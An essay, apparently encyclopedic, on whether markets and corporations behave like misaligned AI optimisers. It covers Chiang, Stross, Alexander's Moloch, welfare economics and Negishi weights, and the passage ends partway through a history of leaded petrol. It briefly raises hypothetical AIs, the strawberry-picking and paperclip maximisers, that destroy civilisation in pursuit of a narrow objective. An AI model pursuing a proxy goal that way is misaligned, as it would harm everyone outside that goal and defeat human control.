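# Markets as misaligned optimisers, and the comparison with state power

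## The claim that markets are misaligned optimisers, and the reply about governments

Several writers on technology argue that a market economy already behaves the way people fear a badly designed artificial intelligence would, by pursuing profit with great skill and ignoring whatever profit leaves out. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, is the best-known statement of the idea. Chiang started from a scenario that Elon Musk had described to Vanity Fair earlier that year. An AI given the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology start-up, which also hopes to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors. He wrote that when Silicon Valley tries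 to imagine superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism."

Some critics accept that markets resemble misaligned optimisers but deny that the resemblance is any reason to feel reassured about AI. Others say that anyone looking for dangerous human organisations should look first at governments, which have armies, prisons and nuclear weapons.

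### The terms of the argument

An *optimiser* is a system that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that score well on some measure, called its *objective*. A navigation app, for example, picks the route with the shortest driving time out of thousands of possible routes. Programmers chose that objective, but an optimiser can also have one that nobody chose. Natural selection, for instance, pushes up the number of surviving offspring.

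People can seldom give an optimiser exactly what they care about as its objective, so they use a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Exam results are a proxy for learning, and a company's profit is a proxy for the good it does its customers. *Misalignment* is a gap between an optimiser's objective and the interests of the people it affects. For example, the navigation app may send rush-hour traffic down a quiet street because its objective includes driving time but not the residents' peace and quiet.

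The typical gap of this kind in markets is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. A nightclub and its guests agree on the price of a ticket, but the neighbours kept awake by the noise have no say in that price. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door and the fruit grower pays nothing for it.

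A proxy may also stop tracking what people want once someone tries to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a call centre counts the calls each worker finishes in an hour because its best workers happen to be quick, and then ties pay to the count. Workers can now raise the number by solving problems faster or by hanging up on difficult callers. Hanging up is much easier, so the count stops being a good guide to service. A more capable optimiser makes the problem worse because it finds more of these easy ways to raise the number, which is why the same worry applies to efficient markets and powerful AI.

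In a *competition trap*, each competitor must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those who do. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* gives the example of a local school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August to give pupils more weeks of teaching before the annual tests. The blogger expects that other schools will have to follow, leaving no school with an advantage and families without their August holidays.

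In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) illustrates a trap with a numerical example. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700 a month.

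If *k* of the other farms run no filter, a farmer earns 700 − *k* dollars with a filter and 1,000 − (*k* + 1) = 999 − *k* dollars without one. Switching the filter off therefore earns the farmer an extra $299 whatever the others do, but it costs the other farmers $999 in total, which is an externality. Once 700 farms have switched off their filters, those that still filter earn nothing, and if all thousand switch off, none of them earns anything. A voluntary pact does not solve this, because each farmer earns the most by running no filter while everyone else signs and keeps to the pact.

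### Three versions of the claim

The claim that markets are misaligned optimisers can mean that the whole market is the optimiser, that each firm is one, or that competition selects for profit regardless of what anyone intends. Writers often shift between these claims, although each calls for different evidence and different remedies.

Tim O'Reilly's *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of a 2017 book by a publisher of computing manuals, is about the whole market. Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. O'Reilly borrows the term "fitness function" from computing, where it means the score a program uses to rank candidate solutions, and he describes recent economic history as a series of changes to that score. After the Second World War, Western governments steered their economies towards full employment. This worked until employers had to raise wages to keep their staff,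 and raised prices to cover the wages. O'Reilly, following the political economist Mark Blyth, treats the resulting inflation as a case of Goodhart's law. This is a loose use of the law, since the employment figures still measured employment accurately but no longer indicated the health of the economy.

Low inflation became the new target in the 1970s, along with a new idea of what companies are for. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives have no social duty beyond making money for shareholders. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling published a paper about managers who look after themselves at the owners' expense, and boards concluded from it that they should pay executives in shares. In 1981 Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, announced that it would sell or close any business that was not first or second in its market. O'Reilly argues that the result is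 a fitness function that "both motivates and coerces companies". Executives grow rich if the share price rises, and risk dismissal or a lawsuit if they put other interests first. He cites the economist William Lazonick, who found that between 2004 and 2013 the Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion, or 51% of their profits, buying back their own shares. Dividends took another 35%, which left 14% to reinvest.

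These figures show how large listed American companies measure success. They do not establish that the market as a whole has one objective, and some of O'Reilly's own material suggests that it does not. He cites the economist Laura Tyson's point that small businesses provide most jobs. He also admires the outdoor retailer REI, owned by its customers, and the fund manager Vanguard, owned by its own funds, both of which have prospered without outside shareholders to please. The history does support the narrower point that people chose the objective of the big listed companies and could choose a different one.

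The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, describes the whole market as a device that gathers scattered knowledge about what people want and what is scarce, and turns it into prices. It can serve people very well under the conditions stated in the welfare theorems of economics, but it goes wrong where prices leave something out.

Charles Stross (2017), another science fiction writer, called individual corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose sole goal is to make paperclips and which turns all the metal in the solar system into them. Companies make different things, such as cars, beer or insurance policies, but they must all bring in money, or else they go bust or a bigger company takes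 them over. Revenue therefore becomes an objective that all firms share. AI theorists call this pattern instrumental convergence, in which systems with quite different final goals come to need the same means.

An obvious objection is that people run companies and can stop them. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, adopts Stross's version of the claim and tries to explain why people so often fail to do so. Companies pay their executives and board members in share options, so the people who ought to restrain the firm gain when it pushes up its share price. His examples include Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors.

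Stross makes a concession that considerably weakens the comparison. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, he says, existing firms have several agendas at once: their stated business, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is in charge at the time. In his account, outsiders can also make a firm change course, though slowly and unreliably. Stross credits regulation with making cars far safer than they were when seat belts and four-wheel brakes were extras, but says regulators typically fail in two ways. An industry's former employees may staff the agency that oversees it, or the rules may arrive too late. In 2011, for example, the European Union required websites to give notice of tracking cookies, but companies already had other ways to track people.

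*Meditations on Moloch* blames competition itself for outcomes that everyone hates and nobody chose. Alexander calls these outcomes Moloch, after the ancient god to whom parents sacrificed children, whose name Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses for everything ugly in modern civilisation. In any contest for some prize, competitors get a chance to give up another value for a better position. Those who take it prosper and the rest disappear. The survivors are then level again, but the value is gone. The post *Moloch*, a commentary on the essay, quotes his example of coffee plantations that discover a pesticide which raises their yield but makes their customers ill. The customers do not know about it, and the government has not yet regulated it. There is now a small gap between selling to customers and serving them, and competition pushes the growers to use the pesticide.

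No grower in this story needs to be greedy. In a passage that Moontower Meta reproduces, Alexander stresses that some companies behave badly only because worse-behaved competitors would otherwise replace them. He finds the same fault in democracy, where politicians abandon good policy when it conflicts with getting elected. They keep prison terms long, for example, for fear that someone they helped to release will commit a murder.

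How well this argument explains real companies depends on how hard they compete. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that it assumes perfect competition, which leaves firms no room for choice and does not exist. Real firms merge, form cartels and make agreements. In early 2000, for example, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were wearing each other out in competition, but they merged when they saw a financial crash coming. Companies also look ahead and copy one another's good ideas, which natural selection cannot do. Nintil also points out that a sweatshop owner who does not care about the workers is not caught in a trap, because he is sacrificing nothing he values. The objection does not refute the fish farm example, where a thousand parties would each have to keep a promise they could profit by breaking. But it does mean that anyone who blames a trap for some harm has to show that the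 companies would have preferred to behave better and could not afford to.

Chiang's essay conflates different versions of the claim. It ends by appealing to companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour, which makes sense if each firm is the optimiser. But if competition does the selecting, a company that changes its behaviour loses business to one that doesn't. Chiang also worries about the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon, but competitive pressure poorly explains what a dominant company does, because such a company has the most freedom to act on scruples. Breaking it up would reduce its power but might well increase the competitive pressure on the smaller companies that result.

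### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Alexander replied to Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, which begins by accepting the comparison between corporations and AI. Alexander counts both corporations and future AIs as non-human optimisers, alongside evolution, which optimises for reproductive success, capitalism, which optimises for money, and politics, which optimises for electability. He argues that either a corporation or a future AI may contain full knowledge of what people value without acting on it. For example, the people who make up Facebook know that friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

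Alexander argues that the likeness between markets and AI does not make fears of AI absurd. A fusion power station would resemble a star because the same process drives both, but this doesn't mean that fusion power stations are impossible, or that stars are the only ones worth discussing. If anything, a shared mechanism is a reason to expect similar behaviour.

Alexander also rejects Chiang's diagnosis that technologists imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. He says that anyone who looks for such resemblances will find them, and illustrates this with a mock explanation of black holes as the fantasy of superstar physicists who suck up their universities' money. He adds that the worry about AI started outside Silicon Valley, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later.

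Chiang also made an argument about AI itself. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human and yet be unable to do what most adults have done, which is to step back and ask whether their course of action is a good idea. He called this capacity insight. But his comparison between AI and corporations weakens this argument. He granted that the people in charge of corporations presumably have insight, and said that capitalism does not reward them for using it. If so, a system can contain plenty of intelligence that never changes what the system pursues, and people who fear AI have been saying much the same about machines.

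Several readers thought that Alexander had attacked a position Chiang never held. One of them, komponisto, commented on the Slate Star Codex post that Chiang's essay is about capitalism, and argues that it is dangerous for the kinds of reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. To conclude from this that AI is safe, komponisto argued, one would first have to assume that capitalism is safe. Chiang's later remarks fit this reading. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports an interview in which he said that most anxieties about technology are really anxieties about how capitalism will use it.

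The defence is about half right. The 2017 essay is mostly about companies, and its criticism of them would stand even if AI turned out to be as dangerous as Musk fears. But Chiang also judged the danger from AI. He wrote that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and he told readers not to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The essay's original title, as the blogger Lloyd recalls it, was that the real danger to civilisation is runaway capitalism, not AI. Chiang needs an argument about AI to support that judgement, and he can't get one from a resemblance to corporations.

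### The reply about governments

Other critics accept that organisations can pursue a metric in ways that harm people, but ask why anyone would start with companies. A reader commenting on the Slate Star Codex post as Conrad Honcho argued that misaligned incentives trouble every economic system, and probably do more damage in those that use state force more freely. Another reader, pontifex, suggested that the real superintelligent AI might be a one-party dictatorship that is building a digital totalitarian state. DeLong counts bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" alongside markets, and his warnings from the twentieth century include the administrative machinery of the Holocaust and the body counts American officials used to measure progress in Vietnam. The worst that most companies can do to a person directly is refuse to deal with them, whereas a government can conscript, imprison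 and kill people. These arguments are about which organisations are more dangerous, and don't show that markets are harmless. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, is among those who have since extended the comparison with human organisations to AI.

*Coercive power* is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, as distinct from offering or refusing a deal. A tax office has coercive power because it can call on the police and the prisons, whereas an employer who threatens to dismiss someone is threatening to end a deal. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. On his account, others may use force only so far as the state permits it.

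*Exit* is the ability to leave an organisation or buy from someone else. The economist Albert Hirschman popularised the term in 1970 and paired it with "voice", the attempt to improve an organisation by complaining or voting. It is usually easier to stop using a shop than to leave a country, because an emigrant needs permission or opportunity to leave and another country that will let them in. But the difficulty varies among both businesses and countries. Chiang complained that it was almost impossible to run an online business without Google's services. Exit doesn't help against an externality, because someone who breathes a factory's smoke may never have bought anything from the factory.

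Comparing a petrol additive, a trading company and a famine requires the same facts about each. What did the organisation involved pursue, and was that a proxy for something else? Whom did it harm, and were they its customers, its subjects or bystanders? Which of them could leave, and how hard was it to do so? Who could correct the organisation, whether a competitor, court, regulator or electorate, and how long did they take?

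## What a competitive price system maximises

Economists have a theory of how an ideal market behaves, one where nobody lies about what they are selling, no firm is big enough to set its own prices, and everything people care about is for sale. Real markets never meet these conditions, but the theory is the fairest place to test the claim that markets are misaligned optimisers. If the ideal market has an objective, economists should be able to write it down, and if that objective differs from people's interests, the difference can't be due to fraud or monopoly.

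### Prices as carriers of knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the central problem for any economy is to use knowledge that no single person has. Finding the best use of resources is only a matter of logic for someone who already has all the facts, but the facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Hayek thought a planning office could not collect such knowledge as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

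Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin now have a reason to use less of it, even if they don't know why it became scarcer. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, so people who use the substitutes also cut back. Tens of thousands of people adjust in this way without anyone ordering them to. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials.

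Hayek thought these adjustments were probably never perfect, but he found it marvel enough that people move in the right direction. But a price leaves out a good deal besides the cause of a shortage. If the price of tin rises because one buyer has offered more, the other buyers cannot tell whether that buyer needs the tin more than they do or has more money.

### The first welfare theorem

A market is in equilibrium when, at the going prices, buyers want exactly as much of each good as sellers offer. By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem requires a market for everything people care about and no externalities. Buyers and sellers must know what they are trading, and none of them may be big enough to move a price. People must also always want a little more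 of something, so that they leave no money unspent.

The proof starts from the assumption that some other arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their income, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something more. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of all that people own plus the profits of firms, which are already as large as they can be at these prices. No possible arrangement is worth more than that, so the better arrangement does not exist.

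The proof fails at its first step when there is an externality. If Ann would be better off without her neighbour's smoke, but there is no market in which she can pay to be rid of it, then her not having done so doesn't show that she couldn't afford to.

Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. If one man owns all the food and would rather keep it, the outcome in which everyone else starves is Pareto efficient, because feeding them would make him worse off. The theorem does not rank efficient outcomes, so it does not yet identify an objective that the market maximises.

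### One dollar, one vote

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, within the limits of the available resources and technology. A person's utility is a number for how well off their consumption makes them. Negishi assumed that each extra unit of consumption adds no more utility than the one before it, and that firms do not become more productive simply by growing.

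Each person's weight in the sum is one divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar. To see why, suppose one more dollar brings a shopper *m* units of utility. The shopper buys each good until the last unit adds *m* times its price to their utility, since otherwise they could gain by switching spending to another good. With a weight of 1/*m*, that last unit adds exactly its price to the weighted sum. The same is true of every other shopper, so nobody could raise the sum by moving a loaf of bread from one person to another.

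Suppose two people have incomes of $90 and $10 a day, and each gets a utility of ln *c* (the natural logarithm) from spending *c* dollars. The marginal utility of a dollar is then 1/*c*, which is 1/90 for the first person and 1/10 for the second, so their weights are the inverses, 90 and 10. The market gives $90 to the first and $10 to the second, which is the division of the $100 that maximises 90 ln *c*₁ + 10 ln *c*₂. This sum counts the first person's welfare nine times as much as the second's. A planner who counted both equally would give them $50 each.

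The same thing happens with particular goods. If both people spend half their income on medicine and there are 50 doses for sale, the price settles at $1, and the richer person gets 45 doses while the poorer gets 5. One more dose would do the poorer person nine times as much good as it would do the richer person.

The figure of nine assumes logarithmic utility. If utility were −1/*c*, so that extra money lost its value faster, the first person would count 81 times as much as the second. If every dollar did everyone the same amount of good, the two would count equally. Many economists say that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's at all, because utility numbers only describe the order of a person's preferences.

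Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, answer that the smallest change a person can notice provides a common unit. A starving person notices the first dollar's worth of bread, whereas someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people notice a change in a weight, for example, only if it is a large enough fraction of what they are already holding. If the same is true of consumption, utility is logarithmic, and under some further assumptions each person's weight in the sum that the market maximises equals their wealth. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar, one vote".

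The weights are unequal because people start with unequal amounts of money, not because they trade. In an economy where money was the only good, nobody would have anything to trade, yet the weights would be just as unequal. A government that moved $40 from the first person to the second would make their weights equal and could then leave the market alone, as long as the transfer did not discourage anyone from working.

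In *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003), DeLong argues that the market outcome is the best of the efficient outcomes only to someone who believes that no transfer of wealth between people would do any good.

Some policy advice relies on this belief implicitly. Economists who model climate change often look for the policy that maximises global welfare. If everyone's welfare counted equally, their models would recommend moving income from rich regions to poor ones, so modellers use Negishi's weights to prevent this. Stanton (2010) objects in *Negishi Welfare Weights* that the weights freeze the current distribution of income, and that most people who use the models do not know the weights are there. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article points out that the weights also affect policies unrelated to redistribution. Suppose the person on $90 gives up 1% of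 their income for a sea wall that saves the person on $10 from losing 5% of theirs. The wall is clearly worth building if the two people count equally, but not with Negishi's weights, because the first person loses 90 cents and the second gains only 50.

### Those who cannot buy anything

Someone with nothing to spend has a weight of zero. A hen in a battery cage affects the price of eggs only if shoppers care about hens and pay more for free-range eggs, and then only the shoppers' feelings count. The same is largely true of people not yet born.

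This is the starting point of a longtermist case against capitalism. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, because so many people may live then. The philosopher John Broome has described how those people's wishes could still affect today's prices. A forester may plant slow-growing oaks to sell the young forest to someone who expects to resell it, and so on until an owner sells the timber centuries from now. But each owner must allow for the risk that war, expropriation or a new law breaks the chain, so the final buyers' wishes count for less the further away they are. The chain also works only for things that people can own and sell. A lower risk of human extinction benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so a company that reduced the risk could charge hardly anyone for it.

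Interest rates make matters worse. Over thirty years, long-term American government debt has paid about 1.7% a year more than inflation. An investor who can earn that much would rather have $20 now than $100 in a century. Suppose a planner discounted the future only for the risk that civilisation will end. The economist Nicholas Stern put that risk at 0.1% a year, and at that rate the planner would give up the $20 for anything over about $22 in a century.

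The economist Tyler Cowen and others defend capitalism by arguing that it speeds up growth, which compounds and leaves later generations far richer. But growth cannot compound for ever, and the growth of the last three centuries also produced climate change and nuclear weapons. A harder problem for the longtermist case against capitalism is that future people cannot vote either. Supporters of that case hope that voters would act on concern for the future more often than firms, which may lose business to competitors if they do. That hope is a reason for governments to tax and subsidise with the future in mind. It is a much weaker reason to replace capitalism, since nobody knows how well the replacement would treat people who have no say in it.

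### A factory and its neighbours

Neighbours who have money may still have no influence on a factory that harms them. Suppose that each year a factory earns its owner $10 million and its smoke does $15 million of harm to people nearby. The owner keeps it running because the harm does not appear in the factory's accounts, but the owner and neighbours together are $5 million a year worse off.

A government can correct this with a tax equal to the harm, an idea economists credit to Arthur Pigou. The owner would earn $10 million but pay $15 million in tax, losing $5 million, and so would rather close. Installing a filter may be better than closing. The table includes one that costs $4 million a year and removes all the smoke.

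| Owner's choice ($ million a year) | Profit without the tax | Profit with the tax | Harm to neighbours | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a filter | 10 | −5 | 15 | −5 |
| Run with a filter | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tax does not reduce the total, because the government receives what the owner pays. It changes the owner's best choice from running the factory without a filter to installing one, which is also best for everyone together. The owner does not have to care about the neighbours, because the tax provides a selfish reason to stop harming them. The tax does not forbid smoke. If the harm were only $3 million, the owner would pay the tax and go without the filter, which would be the right choice because the filter would cost more than the harm it prevented.

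The government has to know how large the harm is, which is difficult when the harm builds up slowly across a whole population, as it did with leaded petrol. Putting the harm in dollars also brings back the problem of unequal weights, because economists often measure a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. If the same smoke drifted over a poor district whose residents could pay only $3 million, a tax based on that figure would leave them breathing it.

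Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, asked when people could solve such problems without a tax. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, economists of nearly every political persuasion had until then accepted Pigou's view of these cases. Coase used the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. He pointed out that the problem has two sides, since protecting the crops means restricting the herd. If bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on whatever makes their joint production most valuable, whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage.

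Suppose there is no filter and the factory's neighbours have a legal right to clean air. The owner would have to pay them at least $15 million a year for permission to pollute, which is more than the factory earns, so it closes. Now suppose the owner has a right to pollute. The neighbours could offer $12 million a year to close the factory, which would leave the owner $2 million better off and the neighbours $3 million better off. The factory therefore closes under either rule, and the law only determines who bears the cost.

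For this to work, the law must settle who has the right, and both sides must know the size of the harm. The neighbours must also be able to raise the money. If the harm falls on 15,000 households at $1,000 each, someone has to find them all and persuade them to pay. Each household does best if the others pay and it does not, which is what ruined the pact among Alexander's fish farmers. Future residents cannot take part. Coase began with free bargaining to make the problem clear, but he did not think real bargaining was free.

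### In what sense a market is an optimiser

Markets are capable. An internet forum post, *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, calls them superintelligent because people who trade produce far more than unorganised people could. But an optimiser must also have an objective and reliably push the world towards it.

The weights in Negishi's sum depend on the market's outcome, which is a problem for treating the sum as the market's objective, though it seems the obvious candidate. A navigation app, by contrast, keeps the same objective when the traffic changes. Suppose the person on $10 a day is a nurse, and an epidemic raises nurses' pay until the two incomes are $60 and $40. In the sum the market maximises, the first person used to count nine times as much as the second and now counts one and a half times as much.

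Negishi's proof starts with any set of weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum of people's utilities, and derives the corresponding prices. At those prices, some people's baskets will cost more than their income and others' will cost less. He lowers the weights of people who have overspent, raises the weights of people with money left over, and uses a theorem about such adjustments to prove that some set of weights balances every budget. The allocation and prices for those weights are an equilibrium. Argenziano and Gilboa note that he wanted the weights mainly as a tool for proving that an equilibrium exists. Under his assumptions, *every* efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, including one that a dictator picked. Finding weights that fit an outcome is therefore no evidence that anything was aiming at it.

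However, the weights do not depend on the outcome if people's incomes are fixed in advance and doubling everything a person consumes doubles their utility. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe the classical result that an equilibrium in such cases maximises a weighted geometric mean of people's utilities, or equivalently a weighted sum of their logarithms. With fixed budgets of $90 and $10, the weights are 90 and 10 before any trade takes place, so the market has an objective in the full sense. But in a real economy most people's income is a wage or a return on property, and the market sets both of these prices.

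The market also has to reach its equilibrium, and price changes may not take it there. In the standard account, a good's price rises when buyers want more than sellers have, and the higher price removes the shortage. But a higher price also makes the sellers richer. When rice becomes more expensive, for example, rice farmers can afford to eat more of their own crop, and the shortage may get worse.

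In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consumers' rationality places few restrictions on an economy's excess demand, the amount by which demand for each good exceeds its supply. If everyone is rational, excess demand changes without sudden jumps as prices change, and it stays the same if all prices double. The value of the shortages must also equal the value of the surpluses, because people spend what they earn. Leaving aside prices close to zero, any pattern of excess demand that meets these three conditions can arise in an economy of perfectly rational consumers. An economy may therefore have several equilibria, all efficient but favouring different people, and its prices may not move towards any of them.

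This is a serious problem for treating a whole economy as one rational person. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, calls the practice unjustified and says it usually leads to misleading conclusions, even if every individual is rational. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a group's preferences have the same structure as its members' only under strong restrictions. One is that each person's utility is linear in what they receive, so a hundredth loaf is worth as much as the first.

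*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gives a simple example of a market that never settles. Three people each own one unit of a different good, say bread, butter and jam. The bread owner wants bread and butter in equal amounts, the butter owner wants butter and jam, and the jam owner wants jam and bread. If all three prices are equal, everyone buys half a unit of each good they want, and nothing is left over.

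Now suppose that bread costs $2 while butter and jam still cost $1 each. The bread owner has $2 to spend and buys two-thirds of a unit each of bread and butter. The butter owner still buys half a unit each of butter and jam, while the jam owner can afford only a third of a unit each of jam and bread. Buyers want exactly as much bread as there is, so its price does not change, even though bread is the good with the wrong price. But there is a shortage of butter and a surplus of jam, so the price of butter rises and the price of jam falls. These changes create a surplus of bread, and its price starts to fall. Butter becomes the expensive good, then jam, then bread again.

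Scarf assumed that each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, and proved that the sum of the squares of the three prices and the product of the prices then stay constant. In this example the sum is 6 and the product is 2. Equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the market can never reach them. Each price rises when its good is in shortage and falls when it is in surplus, as Hayek would have wished, but the prices never settle.

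Scarf found that smoother, less peculiar preferences can also cause instability, and he thought instability was relatively common. But prices settle if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases demand for each of the others. He left open whether economists could learn something about business cycles from his examples, or only that they had assumed the wrong rule for price changes or unrealistic preferences.

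Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, tested Scarf's example in a laboratory, where people traded continuously by posting bids and offers. Average prices circled in the predicted direction, and in versions of the market where theory predicted that prices would settle, they moved towards equilibrium. The experimenters chose what participants would want, so the result is not evidence that real economies circle, but it makes it less plausible that real traders would reach an equilibrium when prices in Scarf's equations do not. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule for changing prices and unstable under another.

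A market is therefore an optimiser in a limited sense. Its shoppers and firms pursue their own objectives, and prices make each of them respond to what the others will pay. If there is money to be made by giving paying customers what they want, someone will usually make it, and this pressure is strong enough to justify much of what Hayek said. But a whole economy generally has no fixed measure that it reliably pushes up, and it has no plan to protect. When a government taxes smoke, prices change and firms respond. Some firms may lobby against the tax, but the lobbying comes from them rather than from the price system.

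Markets can do harm whether or not prices ever settle, because prices respond weakly to the needs of poor people and not at all to harms that nobody has to pay for. Critics can describe this misalignment without supposing that the market is a single agent with a goal.

### A market without workers

The same theory applies to an economy in which machines do all the work, including management. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) argues that a central plan and a market are largely equivalent in such an economy. The argument uses a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who invented a method for planning production in the 1930s.

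In McAllester's model, each production process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. The aim is to maximise the total market value of the goods that reach consumers. Some goods, such as car engines, never reach consumers and so have no market price. By Kantorovich's theorem, a plan cannot be improved by small changes if and only if there are *shadow prices* for these goods at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

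For example, suppose consumers pay $1 for a log and $10 for a chair. One machine turns six logs into a set of planks, and another turns a set of planks into a chair, burning four logs for power. Nobody buys planks for their own use. At a shadow price of $6 for a set of planks, both machines break even. If someone then invented a chair-making machine that burned only two logs, it would make a profit of $2 per chair at these prices, which signals that the plan should change. A planner who wanted the best plan and an owner who wanted a profit would both switch to the new machine.

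The theorem describes a plan that no small change can improve, but does not explain how an economy would reach it. Consumer prices move as production changes, so whoever runs the economy has to keep measuring them. McAllester warns that an automated economy could become misaligned as it evolves, and says that any method of steering it must keep reflecting what consumers buy. The model has no externalities, so a process that poisoned a river would look as good as one that did not.

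McAllester compares buying to voting and notes that rich people have more votes. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he puts fairness aside and does not assume they do. The theorem holds whatever people's incomes are. In a fully automated economy nobody earns a wage, so incomes would depend on who owned the machines and what the government handed out. If one person owned everything and nobody else had money, the best plan would be to make whatever the owner wanted. Equal incomes would prevent this and, in the logarithmic example, would give everyone the same weight. As McAllester also mentions, they would not be enough for a sick person who needs more than others do. They would also still give animals and future people no weight of their own.

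## Leaded petrol: a profitable product that harmed the public

For about half a century, most petrol in the United States contained lead, a poison that damages children's brains. General Motors (GM), Standard Oil of New Jersey (now part of ExxonMobil) and the chemical company DuPont introduced it in the 1920s because it was profitable. The price of petrol covered the cost of adding lead but not the harm the lead caused. This may be the best real-world evidence for comparing markets to misaligned AI, because the companies had warnings before the first sale, knew of safer additives and defended the product for decades.

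### Why lead paid

Petrol engines of the time suffered from knock, in which part of the fuel exploded too early. Knock wasted power and limited how tightly an engine could compress its fuel. In 1916 GM began looking for an additive to prevent it, and in December 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol did so. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, the team had also found other remedies, at least one of them technically better. But lead was cheap, at about a penny a gallon. In 1923 Midgley estimated that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

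Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, prevented knock just as well when it made up 10–20% of the fuel. Midgley knew this, and in internal memos he called alcohol the fuel of the future. Ford, GM's main competitor, reported in 1925 that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of fuel with 10% alcohol cost one or two cents, and it replaced some of the petrol. But anyone could distil alcohol, whereas GM could patent the use of lead in fuel, and its researchers expected lead to be more profitable.

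Whether ethanol could have replaced lead everywhere is less certain. Midgley's figures imply a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so a 10% blend would have required 600 million gallons of alcohol a year during Prohibition. Kovarik acknowledges that even historians of public health have tended to assume that cars needed lead. But refiners had other alternatives to lead. They were already selling petrol blended with benzene, and new refining methods also reduced knock.

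The harm was an externality that fell on everyone who breathed exhaust fumes, including drivers who bought other fuels. Parents could not have shown which company's petrol had harmed their child, even if they had known about the harm.

### How the harm lasted

In October 1922 a chemist named William Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. An official there proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had done experiments but that the average street would probably have no detectable lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

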